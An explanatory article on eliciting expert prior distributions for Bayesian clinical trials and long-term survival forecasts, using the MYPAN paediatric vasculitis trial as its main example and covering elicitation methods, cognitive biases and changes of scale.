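# Eliciting prior distributions from clinical experts, and using them when data are sparse or censored

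## What an elicited prior is and when it matters

Prior elicitation is a structured way of questioning experts about an unknown quantity and turning their answers into a probability distribution. The quantity might be the proportion of patients who go into remission on a drug, or the proportion still alive ten years after an operation. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst can use this distribution as the prior, a summary of what people knew before a study began, and then update it with the study's data. Medical researchers use elicited priors mainly when they expect little data, as in trials of rare diseases and forecasts of survival beyond the end of a trial.

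Childhood polyarteritis nodosa, a severe inflammation of the blood vessels, affects about one child in a million. Almost all untreated patients die, but aggressive suppression of the immune system reduces mortality to about 4%. The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, can cause infertility and cancer, so paediatricians would prefer a milder one, mycophenolate mofetil, provided its remission rate is no more than ten percentage points lower. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2015), in *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion*, calculated that a conventional trial would need 513 children on each drug to have a 90% chance of showing this, if both drugs bring 70% of patients into remission. Recruiting that many would take well over 30 years, and the planners thought they could recruit about 40 in four years.

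The MYPAN trial compared mycophenolate mofetil with cyclophosphamide for inducing remission in children. No one had run a randomised trial in these patients before, but some doctors had experience of treating them. Fifteen such specialists met for two days and agreed on a distribution for the proportion of children who reach remission within six months on cyclophosphamide, with a most likely value of 70% and a 90% probability of lying between 30% and 91%. The statisticians estimated that this wide distribution held about as much information as results from five patients. That would add little in most of medicine, but MYPAN randomised only 11 children, five of them to cyclophosphamide, according to *Mycophenolate mofetil versus cyclophosphamide for remission induction*, the 2021 report of its results.

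### Updating a prior with data

Write θ for the unknown quantity and y for the data. The prior, p(θ), describes what is known about θ before the data arrive. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of θ, and it comes from the statistical model. The posterior, p(θ | y), is the distribution for θ once the data are in. Bayes' theorem connects them:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

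The denominator does not depend on θ and only rescales the result so that the total probability is one. The posterior is therefore the prior multiplied by the likelihood, then rescaled.

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood is easy when each patient either succeeds or fails and the unknown is the proportion p who succeed. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* (Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, 2014), which sets out the statistics of the same trial, uses a beta distribution for the remission rate on cyclophosphamide. Beta distributions are a family of curves between 0 and 1, with height proportional to p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1). Raising a shifts the curve towards 1, raising b shifts it towards 0, and raising both together makes it narrower. If s of n patients reach remission, the likelihood is proportional to p^s (1−p)^(n−s). The exponents add, so the posterior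 is another beta distribution, with the s successes added to a and the n − s failures added to b.

A beta distribution with a = 3.5 and b = 2 closely matches the fifteen specialists' opinion. Its mean is 3.5/5.5, or 64%, somewhat below the peak because the curve has a long tail towards low values. Suppose that 20 children then take cyclophosphamide and 8 (40%) reach remission. The posterior is a beta distribution with a = 11.5 and b = 14. Its mean is 11.5/25.5, or 45%, and its central 90% interval runs from about 29% to 61%, roughly half the width of the prior's. If the prior and the model are accepted, there is now about a 70% chance that the remission rate is below a half.

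### Uncertainty about a proportion and chance between patients

All of this concerns a single number, the proportion of eligible children who would reach remission. Statisticians call uncertainty about such a number epistemic because it comes from lack of knowledge, and enough data would remove it. Whether the next child reaches remission is partly a matter of chance, and this aleatory uncertainty would remain even if everyone knew the proportion exactly. Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in their vocabulary in *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes*, a guide funded by NICE, the body that appraises treatments for the health service in England. They use "proportion" for the fact about the population and reserve "probability" for an expert's opinion about it. Data could reveal the proportion to any accuracy but never a correct probability distribution for it,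 because the distribution describes somebody's state of knowledge.

Facilitators ask experts about the proportion of patients who reach remission, and an expert who answers about particular patients instead will give a different distribution. Even if the remission rate were known to be 70%, the number of remissions among 20 children would vary, falling between 11 and 17 about nine times in ten. A doctor picturing the next 20 patients would add this variation to their uncertainty about the drug and state too wide a range. A question about only the next patient wouldn't show how sure a doctor is, because a doctor who is certain that the rate is 64% and a doctor who holds the wide distribution above would both give that child a 64% chance of remission.

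### Survival, hazard and censoring

Many trials record the time until an event, often death, rather than success or failure. Take 100 patients who start treatment on the same day. The survivor function, S(t), is the proportion still alive at time t, so if 80 are alive after a year, S(1) = 0.80. The hazard is the rate of death among those still alive. Counted in whole years, it is the share of patients alive at the start of a year who die during it, which makes 20% for the first year. Here are two ways the same cohort might continue:

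| End of year | Alive if the yearly risk stays at 20% | Alive if 20 patients die every year | Yearly risk if 20 patients die every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 2 | 64 | 60 | 25% |
| 3 | 51 | 40 | 33% |
| 4 | 41 | 20 | 50% |

When a survivor function S(t) falls in a straight line, the hazard rises, which is easy to miss on a graph. In continuous time, the hazard is h(t) = −d log S(t)/dt, and S(t) is the exponential of minus the hazard accumulated up to t, so either function determines the other.

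Real patients join a trial at different times, and the analysts have to close the data on some date. If a patient joined eight months before that date and is still alive, their survival time is censored, meaning the analysts know only that it exceeds eight months. In the table, a trial that ended after one year would produce the same data under both futures, even though one has twice as many survivors at year four.

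NICE routinely faces this problem. It usually appraises a drug shortly before or after it is licensed, and Oakley and colleagues note that for cancer drugs this often means immature survival data with heavy censoring. Statistical models that look almost identical over the trial period can diverge widely afterwards, giving different estimates of the drug's cost-effectiveness.

### Why the prior fades with more data

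With a beta prior, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed proportion. The weight on the prior mean is (a + b)/(a + b + n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The next table shows the posterior mean under three priors when 40% of patients reach remission. The flat prior (a = b = 1) treats every remission rate as equally likely. The last column uses the specialists' prior with both a and b multiplied by ten, as if they had been far more confident.

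| Patients | Remissions | Flat prior | Specialists' prior | Same prior, ten times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 43% | 52% | 62% |
| 20 | 8 | 41% | 45% | 57% |
| 500 | 200 | 40% | 40% | 42% |

The choice of prior moves the estimate by 19 percentage points with five patients and by about two with 500. When patients' outcomes are independent given θ, the logarithm of the posterior is the logarithm of the prior plus one term for each patient, so the prior counts once, however many patients there are. The exception is a value to which the prior gives zero probability, which stays at zero whatever the data. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a new drug that might cause blood clots. Few people have taken it, so any conclusion about the risk will depend largely on the prior.

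Counting patients can overstate how much data there is. In a model with a constant hazard, the standard error of the log hazard is about one over the square root of the number of deaths, so eight deaths among 1,000 patients give no more precise an estimate than eight among 100. Even 10,000 patients followed for one year give no direct evidence about survival at year four, so any conclusion about it comes from the model and the prior.

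A small Bayesian trial can improve on what doctors knew before, but it cannot support conclusions as firm as those of a large trial, whatever prior it uses. Hampson and colleagues wrote in their 2014 paper that if a definitive answer needs hundreds of patients, "then that is what is needed", and they called their own methods a last resort for when recruiting that many is not feasible.

### Where else a prior can come from

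Instead of asking experts, analysts can use a default prior, chosen by a formal rule or by convention to add little information or to keep the estimates stable. Such priors are sometimes less neutral than they look. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, advise against practically flat ones, such as a normal distribution with a variance of a million. Placed on the log-odds ratio between two drugs, that prior implies a more than 99% probability that one drug multiplies the odds of remission by over 20,000 compared with the other. This would do little harm in a large trial. But FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, warns that a supposedly uninformative prior can have a large effect on the estimates when the data are weak. The guidance also covers sceptical priors,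 which give low probability to very large effects and might suit a drug if closely related drugs have repeatedly failed.

A prior can also come from historical data. The maker of Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*, used a Bayesian model to include results from an earlier placebo-controlled trial in the analysis of its final trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. Historical data may not fully apply to the new patients, so analysts usually give them less weight. Adult results carried over at full weight, for example, would often outweigh whatever a trial in children found.

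Someone has to judge how much to discount the data, and experts can help. The MYPAN specialists considered how far a trial in a related disease applied to their own patients, and their final prior included its results at reduced weight. The FDA accepts that formal elicitation may help in deciding how much to borrow, though it wants companies to consult it first. An elicited prior may therefore contain considerable data. It differs from other priors in that named experts answered set questions, and their answers determine a whole distribution, including how unsure they were.

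Much of what is called expert input in health technology assessment is not elicitation in this sense. Typically, an analyst has already fitted a survival model and asks clinicians whether the curve looks plausible. Oakley and colleagues class this as unstructured, along with asking only for a best estimate of, say, ten-year survival. Neither exercise produces a distribution that could serve as a prior in Bayes' theorem. Showing clinicians the curve first can also cause anchoring, in which people start from a value they have seen and adjust too little.

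O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, answers the objection that an elicited prior is only opinion by arguing that judgement enters every part of scientific work and should be made as carefully and openly as possible. The objection still has some force in a small trial, because a careless prior can determine the result, and it applies most strongly to elicitation done without a fixed procedure.

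### From the 1960s to formal protocols

The idea of probability as a personal degree of belief goes back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed it over the following decades. Practical work on obtaining such probabilities from people began in the 1960s, and Mikkola and colleagues date prior elicitation from Robert Winkler's work in 1967. In *Re-examining informative prior elicitation*, Hahn observes that many later methods aimed at the conjugate priors of Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. These are families, like the beta for success-or-failure data, in which the posterior has the same form as the prior, so updating takes only simple arithmetic.

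In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described mental shortcuts, such as anchoring, that lead people to make systematic errors when they judge probabilities. Researchers responded with protocols, which are written procedures for questioning experts, designed to keep such errors small. Roger Cooke published one in 1991, and in 2014 the European Food Safety Authority recommended three for use with groups of experts.

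Elicitation spread slowly in clinical trials. In *Prior Elicitation for Use in Clinical Trial Design and Analysis*, Azzolina, Berchialla and colleagues (2021) found 42 papers on the subject: two from 1992 to 2000, ten from 2001 to 2008, and 30 from 2009 to late 2020. They searched only for the phrase "prior elicitation", so they will have missed work that used other terms, but the field was clearly small. Mikkola and colleagues blamed the limited use of elicitation on methods that worked only for particular models, software that did not fit into analysts' usual tools, and a shortage of convincing success stories. This was their own assessment, since nobody had studied the question systematically.

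Official bodies have since become more receptive. In its methods manual, NICE prefers structured elicitation to informal opinion, and the 2025 guide by Oakley and colleagues explains how to do it for long-term survival. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (2026) introduces one of the protocols to trialists studying rare diseases, which number more than 7,000 and together affect some 300 million people. Yet most of the cancer drug submissions to NICE that Oakley and colleagues reviewed had not used structured elicitation.

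## Turning a few judgements into a probability distribution

Facilitators ask experts for a few numbers, usually between three and five, and look for a curve that fits them. A facilitator could not simply have asked the MYPAN specialists for their prior, because doctors do not think in terms of the parameters a and b of a beta distribution. A complete distribution also gives a probability for every possible range of remission rates, far more than anyone can judge directly.

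A facilitator can name a value and ask the expert for a probability, as in "How likely is it that fewer than 30% of patients reach remission?", or name a probability and ask for a value, as in "What remission rate is the true rate equally likely to be above or below?" Oakley and colleagues know of no conclusive evidence that either way is better, but they prefer to start by asking for values because software can then always fit a curve to the answers.

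### Quartiles and tertiles

Suppose a facilitator wants one specialist's distribution for the percentage of patients who reach remission on a drug. In the quartile method, the specialist writes down five numbers in private, without suggestions from the facilitator.

The first two judgements are plausible limits, L and U, say 10% and 65%. The specialist should find it very surprising if the true rate lay outside them. To test the upper limit, the facilitator asks the specialist to imagine a study reporting a rate of 67%. If the specialist would suspect a mistake in the study, the limit can stand, but if 67% seems possible, the limit should go up. The limits do not have to correspond to exact probabilities. The facilitator asks for them first so that the specialist considers the whole range before settling on a favourite value.

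Next, the specialist judges the median, M, to be 30%, meaning that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below it. The specialist still has the limits in mind, and they may influence this answer, but O'Hagan argues in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that their effects are in opposite directions and should roughly cancel out. The lower quartile, Q1, splits the range below the median into two equally likely parts, and the upper quartile, Q3, does the same above it. The specialist gives 25% for Q1 and 40% for Q3. Facilitators explain that Q1 is usually nearer to M than to L, since values close to L are barely plausible.

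The five numbers mark out four ranges: 10–25%, 25–30%, 30–40% and 40–65%. If the specialist's judgements are consistent, each range has a 25% chance of containing the true rate. As a check, the facilitator offers an imaginary bet, in which the specialist picks one range and wins a prize if it contains the true rate. A specialist who clearly prefers the top range has set Q3 too low.

The facilitator can also use bets to elicit the judgements themselves. Falconer and colleagues describe a wheel with a grey sector, where the expert chooses between winning if the wheel stops on grey and winning if the event happens. The facilitator changes the size of the sector until the expert has no preference. Building a whole distribution this way takes many bets and can exhaust the expert, so betting is more useful as a check.

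The tertile method replaces the quartiles with two values that divide the possibilities into three equally likely parts. Some experts may find thirds easier to judge than quarters, but most doctors are unfamiliar with either method and need training. Both methods concentrate on the middle of the distribution, and tertiles provide less information about extreme values because they lie closer to the median than quartiles do.

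### The roulette method

In the roulette method, or "bins and chips", the facilitator divides the plausible range into about ten bins and the expert distributes counters among them. If the expert has 20 counters and puts four in the bin for 30–35%, that range gets a probability of 20%. The expert sees a histogram build up and can adjust it. LSHTM's *Bayesian treatment comparison using parametric mixture priors computed from elicited histograms* describes the method's use before a 70-patient trial in childhood nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disease. Seventeen physicians made histograms for each of two treatments, and the statisticians fitted a prior to every histogram.

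However, a bad choice of bins can defeat the method. If the bins are ten percentage points wide and an expert thinks ten-year survival is between 2% and 8%, all the counters go into the first bin. The facilitator learns only that the expert is sure survival is below 10%, and can't tell whether the expert's curve is concentrated near 2% or near 8%.

Software needs information about each side of the distribution. For the curves that analysts normally use for survival, the package that Oakley and colleagues recommend requires at least one cumulative probability between 0 and 0.4 and another between 0.6 and 1. Quartiles and tertiles always meet this condition. Bins meet it only if their edges fall in suitable places, and the facilitator can choose such edges only by already knowing roughly what the expert thinks.

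Even well-placed bins can distort the answers, because people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they see. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. One group saw seven categories, while the other saw the first three of these and "all other problems". The second group gave the three shared categories higher probabilities. O'Hagan saw a similar pattern when he asked people on a training course how many medals China would win at the next Olympics. The range below 60 medals received an average probability of 7.7% as a single bin, but 10.4% when it was split in two. This was one small class, so the result proves little by itself. O'Hagan adds that experts are tempted to arrange their counters into a pleasing shape, and recommends asking for quartiles or tertiles instead.

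### Fitting a curve and reading it back

Each judgement pairs a value x_i with a probability p_i that the quantity is no greater than x_i. The specialist's quartiles give three pairs: 25% with 0.25, 30% with 0.5 and 40% with 0.75. The plausible limits usually play no part in the fitting. The facilitator chooses a family of distributions, and F(x; θ) denotes the probability of a value up to x when the family's parameters are θ. The software then searches for the θ that minimises

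R(θ) = Σ_i (p_i − F(x_i; θ))²

For the beta family, θ is the pair a and b. There is generally no formula for the answer, so the computer finds it by repeatedly improving a guess.

These three quartiles come from an example in *Getting Started with SHELF*, a guide to the free software for the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, one of the main protocols. The best-fitting beta distribution has parameters *a* of about 5.5 and *b* of about 11.7. It cannot match all three judgements, because it has only two parameters and the specialist's lower quartile is five points below the median while the upper quartile is ten above. The table compares it with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve.

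| | Specialist | Fitted beta | Fitted log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the rate is below 25% | 25% | 28% | 27% |
| Probability that the rate is below 30% | 50% | 46% | 47% |
| Probability that the rate is below 40% | 75% | 77% | 77% |
| Rate with a 1% chance of being lower | not asked | 10% | 14% |
| Rate with a 1% chance of being higher | not asked | 60% | 70% |

A fitted curve may be acceptable even if it misses an expert's stated values by three or four percentage points. In *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) consider it an advantage that the curve need not pass exactly through those values, since experts are rarely confident of the precise figures they give. For example, an expert who gives a median of 10% may be unable to explain why it wasn't 13%.

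The facilitator then tells the specialist what the curve implies beyond the judgements they gave. Oakley and colleagues suggest using the 1st, 10th, 90th and 99th percentiles, which for this beta distribution are about 10%, 18%, 47% and 60%. The specialist should almost rule out a remission rate below 10%, but not one below 18%. The curve is too narrow if a rate below 10% seems quite possible to them, and too wide if they would rule out even 17%. The same test applies at the upper end. If the specialist objects, the facilitator revises the judgements or tries another family of distributions, then fits again.

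### When several curves fit

Feedback cannot remove all the uncertainty about the curve. The log-normal distribution in the table fits the specialist's quartiles slightly better than the beta does, but has a much longer upper tail. The specialist has said nothing so far that favours one over the other.

Given a lower and an upper limit, the software fits normal, Student-t, log-normal, log Student-t, gamma and beta distributions to the same judgements. The log Student-t fits best in this example, but closeness of fit is a weak reason to choose a distribution when there are only three points to fit. The log Student-t also gives a probability of between 1% and 2% that more than 100% of patients reach remission, which is a good reason to prefer the beta, as the guide suggests.

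More flexible methods join the points with straight lines or a smooth curve, or treat the expert's whole distribution as unknown and calculate a range of curves consistent with the judgements. Bojke and colleagues think this last approach better represents what the analyst doesn't know, but it needs heavy computation and may be too slow to give feedback during a meeting. They also knew of no accessible software for it. They think a standard family of distributions will often be enough when there are so few judgements.

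Relying on a single family of distributions seems reasonable if the question is whether the remission rate is nearer 30% or 50%. It is less safe if the decision depends on a rare harm or an unusually good outcome, because the choice of family then strongly affects the answer. The analyst can repeat the calculation with each acceptable curve and, if the conclusion changes, ask the expert directly about the tail.

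### Knowledge counted in patients

In 1967, Robert Winkler proposed a more direct method, called the equivalent prior sample method. An expert estimates a proportion and says how many patients' results would be as informative as the expert's own knowledge. If the expert estimates ten-year survival at 10% and considers this knowledge equivalent to results from ten patients, the prior is a beta distribution with a = 1 (survivors) and b = 9 (deaths).

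Working backwards from the usual beta updating, we can read any beta distribution with parameters a and b as the result of starting with both parameters at zero and then seeing a successes among a + b patients. The zero starting values are a formal device for representing no information.

The arithmetic is simple, but it requires a judgement that people make badly. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) summarises experiments in which people gave the same probability that men's average height would exceed six feet in samples of 10, 100 and 1,000 men. People who overlook the effect of sample size to that extent are unlikely to be reliable at expressing their own uncertainty as a number of patients.

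The conversion is more useful in the other direction, for checking how many patients a fitted distribution is equivalent to. The specialist's beta distribution above is equivalent to about 17 patients. *Eliciting a Dirichlet Distribution*, another guide to the SHELF software, has an example with quartiles of 50%, 55% and 60% for the proportion with a good outcome. The beta distribution fitted to those quartiles has a = 24.9 and b = 20.4, which is equivalent to about 45 patients.

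Oakley and colleagues show how fitting a distribution can expose an implausible claim. In their example, an expert puts the median for long-term survival at 5% and is 99% certain that the true figure lies between 3% and 7%. The fitted beta distribution has a = 48 and b = 900, which is equivalent to having followed 948 patients and seen 48 survive. Knowledge equivalent to following 50 patients would give a 99% interval from below 1% to about 16%.

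If the expert has treated only a few dozen such patients, the narrow interval suggests overconfidence but does not prove it. The expert may also understand how the disease progresses or how the drug works, and there is no obvious way to convert that knowledge into a number of patients. Oakley and colleagues would report the figure to experts but warn them to interpret it cautiously. Statisticians also use effective sample size more generally to measure how much a prior contributes to an analysis.

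### Overconfidence, anchoring and availability

The 948-patient example is hypothetical, but many experiments have found intervals that were too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which people gave two values that they thought had a 1% and a 99% chance of exceeding the truth. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside these limits, but in most of the studies about 30% did. Falconer and colleagues cite research in which 95% intervals contained as few as 65% of the true values.

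Tversky and Kahneman attributed the narrow intervals to people anchoring on their own best estimates. In one demonstration of anchoring, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it showed, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

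Questions about probability can create anchors too. O'Hagan asked people on ten training courses for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability that there were more than 2 million. About 90 people answered the questions in each order. On average, those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both questions, and this held within each course, with one exception. This is one reason why the expert supplies every number in the quartile method.

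If anchoring on a best estimate narrows intervals, asking for probabilities should have a different effect, because people then naturally start from even odds. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group gave values they thought had a 10% or 90% chance of exceeding the true value. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave odds on them. They should have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1. Compared with the true values, the first group's distributions were too narrow and the second group's were too wide. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that combining the two methods might produce about the right width. Bojke and colleagues still find the evidence conflicting on which method reduces bias.

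People also barely distinguish between high levels of certainty. O'Hagan asked course participants to plan a taxi journey to Heathrow that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure of not exceeding, and others a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. This was again a single small class, but the result suggests that an expert's "95% interval" may mean little more than a range that is very likely to contain the truth. Eliciting quartiles avoids the problem because experts only have to judge whether ranges are equally likely.

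Availability is the tendency to judge something more common when examples come easily to mind. A doctor who has just treated a patient with a blood clot may overestimate the risk of clots, and a few memorable long-term survivors may raise an estimate of ten-year survival. In an experiment by Chapman and Chapman, people without clinical training looked at supposed patients' drawings and diagnoses. They greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients drew peculiar eyes, and still saw a link even when suspicious patients drew them less often than others did. Most protocols have experts review the collected evidence before they answer, so that they rely less on memory.

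### How far to trust the research on bias

The experiments support these precautions, but they are weak evidence of how large a clinician's errors will be, because many of them tested students on general knowledge. O'Hagan also points out that researchers may favour questions with surprising answers, in which case even sensible intervals would miss the true value too often.

Kynn (2008), in *The ‘heuristics and biases’ bias in expert elicitation*, argues that statisticians treated the work of the early 1970s as definitive, although psychologists disputed it at the time and later research "largely refuted many of the claims". In Kynn's account, statisticians almost completely ignored more than a decade of work on the framing of questions, on models of how people think, and on the frequency effect, whereby people often reason better with counts than with probabilities. Even Tversky and Kahneman's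 later papers, which softened their view of human bias, received far fewer citations than the early ones, according to Oakley and colleagues' summary of the criticism.

The criticism fairly describes what statisticians cite, but the wheel-of-fortune and narrow-interval findings still stand. It counts most against fixed corrections, such as widening every expert's interval by the same factor, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the question. It is a weaker argument against precautions such as sharing the evidence, which Oakley and colleagues observe is good practice whether or not experts would otherwise have relied on memorable cases.

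Experts can also be too cautious about long-term survival. A survival proportion must lie between 0 and 1, and the trial data often narrow the range further, so an expert can easily give an interval that almost certainly contains the truth but is too wide to be of much use. Oakley and colleagues expect overconfidence mainly when the survivor function later changes course in a way no expert foresaw.

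## The scale on which experts are asked

A doctor can picture the proportion of patients who reach remission, and the beta distributions described so far apply directly to that proportion. But while clinicians think in percentages and months (the natural scale), models often use log-odds ratios, log hazard ratios or Weibull shapes (the model scale). The MYPAN specialists, for instance, answered in percentages, although the statisticians' model compared the two drugs by a log-odds ratio. A facilitator who asks on the model scale may get a number that doesn't mean what the doctor thinks it means, but answers given on the natural scale have to be translated, and the translation can add beliefs that the doctor never held.

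If p is the proportion of patients who reach remission, the odds of remission are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A proportion of 50% has log-odds of zero. Every real number is the log-odds of some proportion between 0 and 1, so an analyst can put a normal distribution on the log-odds without giving any probability to impossible proportions such as 110%. An odds ratio is the odds on one drug divided by the odds on another.

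### The argument for asking about observable quantities

Most statisticians who write about elicitation advise asking experts only about observable quantities, which anyone could count or time by following enough patients. They reason that elicitation is meant to capture what experts know, and that clinicians, who learn by treating patients and reading trial reports, know what percentage of patients recover and how long they live. Once the analysts have chosen a model, a formula relates its parameters to these percentages and times, and a computer can apply that formula more reliably than a doctor can.

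*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) describes a 1996 method called conditional means priors. The expert gives a distribution for the response rate at each of a few doses, and software converts these into a prior for the model's coefficients. One objection is that the conversion depends on the model, so the same opinion gives different priors under different models. Suppose a doctor's best guesses are that 40% of patients respond at 10 mg and 70% at 50 mg. The coefficient is 0.031 per milligram in a logistic model, where the log-odds rise in a straight line with dose, and 0.019 in a probit model, which uses the normal curve. Yet both models predict a response rate of about 52% at 25 mg. A doctor asked for the coefficient would have needed to know which model the statistician was using.

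The translation is harmless here because the two models give nearly the same results at the doses that matter. It does more harm when the model describes the disease poorly, or when the analyst uses the model far from the values the expert considered. Mikkola and colleagues note that some parameters, such as the weight of a star, have a meaning outside any model, while others have meaning only within one. They add that statisticians still disagree about whether elicitation should depend on the model.

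There is little direct evidence that natural-scale questions give more accurate priors. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, reviewed 41 publications on elicitation for clinical trials, but looked mainly at what trialists did rather than how well it worked. They report that proportions come closest to the way clinicians make decisions. They also found that experts who complete a questionnaire without a statistician's help quite often answer on the wrong scale.

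### What a prior on one scale implies on another

A prior on one quantity determines a prior on anything calculated from it, which statisticians call an induced prior. For example, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on the log-odds of remission gives about 65% probability to remission rates below 1% or above 99%, and only 17% to rates between 10% and 90%. Hardly any doctor would believe that about a drug worth testing, even though the prior looks uninformative on the log-odds scale. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the range from 10% to 90% gets 86%, close to the 80% it would have if every remission rate were equally likely.

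Vague priors on the natural scale can cause trouble too. Sokolova and colleagues consider a trial of two drugs in which the analyst gives each drug's response rate an independent uniform prior. The resulting prior for the difference between the rates is triangular, running from −100 to +100 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 41 points. They consider differences of 15 points or less in either direction typical, but this prior gives that range only 28% probability and gives 25% to differences of more than 50 points. An analyst interested in the difference therefore needs to check its prior, even if the two separate priors seem reasonable.

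### Differences, ratios and skewed beliefs

An odds ratio of 2 raises a remission rate from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%, which are gains of 8, 17 and 5 percentage points. A doctor's estimate of "about 15 points better" therefore gives an odds ratio only when combined with a remission rate on the control drug. If that rate is 90%, a 15-point gain is impossible because the total would exceed 100%. Morgan and colleagues note that normal distributions suit log-odds ratios better than differences between proportions, which are bounded, but that clinicians may find the differences easier to judge.

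Changing the scale also changes the shape of a distribution. Suppose the log-odds ratio has a normal distribution, and the odds ratio has a median of 2 and a 95% interval from 0.75 to 5.3. The distribution is symmetric on the log scale, but on the ordinary scale it has a long upper tail, with a mean of 2.3 and a peak at about 1.6. The median and quartiles still correspond after the change of scale, because half of the probability still lies on each side of 2, but the most likely value shifts. If a doctor says that the most likely odds ratio is 2 and the analyst centres the normal distribution there, the prior peaks at 1.6, which is another reason to ask for quartiles.

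Experts may also give symmetric answers because they think they have to. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes more than 30 elicitations at the drug company GSK. Experts there often felt obliged to draw a bell-shaped curve because they had seen little else in their statistical training, so the facilitators began showing them lopsided examples.

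A second problem at GSK was that experts sometimes thought a drug might do nothing but was very unlikely to do harm. A curve with a single peak represents this belief badly. Experts tended to shift the whole curve towards larger benefits to keep it from covering negative effects. The facilitators instead asked for the probability that the drug had any benefit, and then for a distribution of the response rate assuming that it did. One panel put the probability of some benefit at 80%. The prior for the new drug's response rate therefore gave 80% weight to the panel's distribution for a working drug and 20% to its distribution for standard care.

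Morgan and colleagues cite research showing that experts are poor at stating standard deviations directly. Experts can express their own uncertainty as quartiles instead, but some models also need a prior for how much patients differ from one another. One method in the review asks what proportion of patients have outcomes in a given interval, from which one can calculate the standard deviation. Suppose that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg on average and that patients' responses follow a normal curve. If half of the patients have a fall of between 0 and 20 mmHg, the standard deviation is about 15 mmHg; if 70% do, it is about 10. A doctor who is 90% sure that the proportion lies between 50% and 70% is therefore 90% sure that the standard deviation lies between about 10 and 15 mmHg.

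### From survival percentages to a Weibull curve

The Weibull distribution is a common model for survival times. Its survivor function is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ is the time at which about 37% of patients are still alive, and the shape κ controls the hazard. If κ is 1 the hazard is constant, if κ is above 1 it rises with time, and if κ is below 1 it falls. Few doctors have an opinion about κ, but two survival percentages determine it:

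κ = log[log S(t₂) / log S(t₁)] / log(t₂/t₁)

Suppose a doctor expects 80% of patients to be alive at one year and 30% at five years. The ratio log 0.30 / log 0.80 is 5.40, so κ = log 5.40 / log 5, or about 1.05, and λ is about 4.2 years. On the fitted curve, 8% are still alive at ten years. The next table keeps the five-year figure at 30% and varies the one-year figure.

| Alive at 1 year | Alive at 5 years | Shape κ | Implied alive at 10 years |
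|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | 0.89 | 11% |
| 80% | 30% | 1.05 | 8% |
| 85% | 30% | 1.24 | 6% |
| 90% | 30% | 1.51 | 3% |

If a Weibull curve is fitted to a doctor's estimates of one-year and five-year survival, raising the one-year estimate while keeping the five-year estimate fixed lowers the predicted survival at ten years. If 90% of patients survive the first year and only 30% survive five, the hazard must have risen in between, and under a Weibull curve it has to keep rising. But the doctor said nothing about year ten and may think that patients who live for five years are mostly safe. Small changes in the one-year estimate can also reverse the direction of the hazard. With five-year survival still at 30%, the hazard falls throughout if the doctor puts one-year survival at 78% but rises throughout at 80%, and nobody knows one-year survival that precisely.

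Oakley and colleagues point out that using this approach to predict long-term survival is circular. Analysts consult experts because they cannot determine from the data which family of curves to use, and then choose a family to represent what the experts think. The Weibull translation is safer within the period that the expert's answers cover. Beyond that period, the choice of time points matters as much as the formula.

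Experts can also misread a survival curve. A straight line, as in the earlier cohort that lost 20 patients every year, means a rising hazard, because the same number of deaths comes from fewer survivors each year. Oakley and colleagues recommend covering this in the experts' training. For predictions of long-term survival, they suggest asking experts for numerical judgements about survival but only qualitative ones about the hazard, such as what might make it rise or fall.

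Survival percentages must also be coherent, since the proportion alive can never increase over time. Suppose an analyst elicits 30% for five-year survival and 20% for ten-year survival, each with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and treats the two as independent normal distributions. In about a quarter of random draws, more patients are alive at ten years than at five. The analyst can avoid this by asking what share of five-year survivors will live to year ten and multiplying that share by the five-year survival proportion. A Weibull survival curve is also always coherent, but it can take very few shapes.

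### Asking for months instead

An expert who finds percentages at fixed times awkward can give times for fixed percentages. Prajapati, Stamey and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation of Priors for the Weibull Distribution*, ask four questions about 100 similar patients:

1. How long will it most likely take until only half remain?
2. What is the most optimistic, yet reasonable, guess for that time?
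3. How much longer will it take until half of those 50 remain?
4. What is the most optimistic guess for that extra time?

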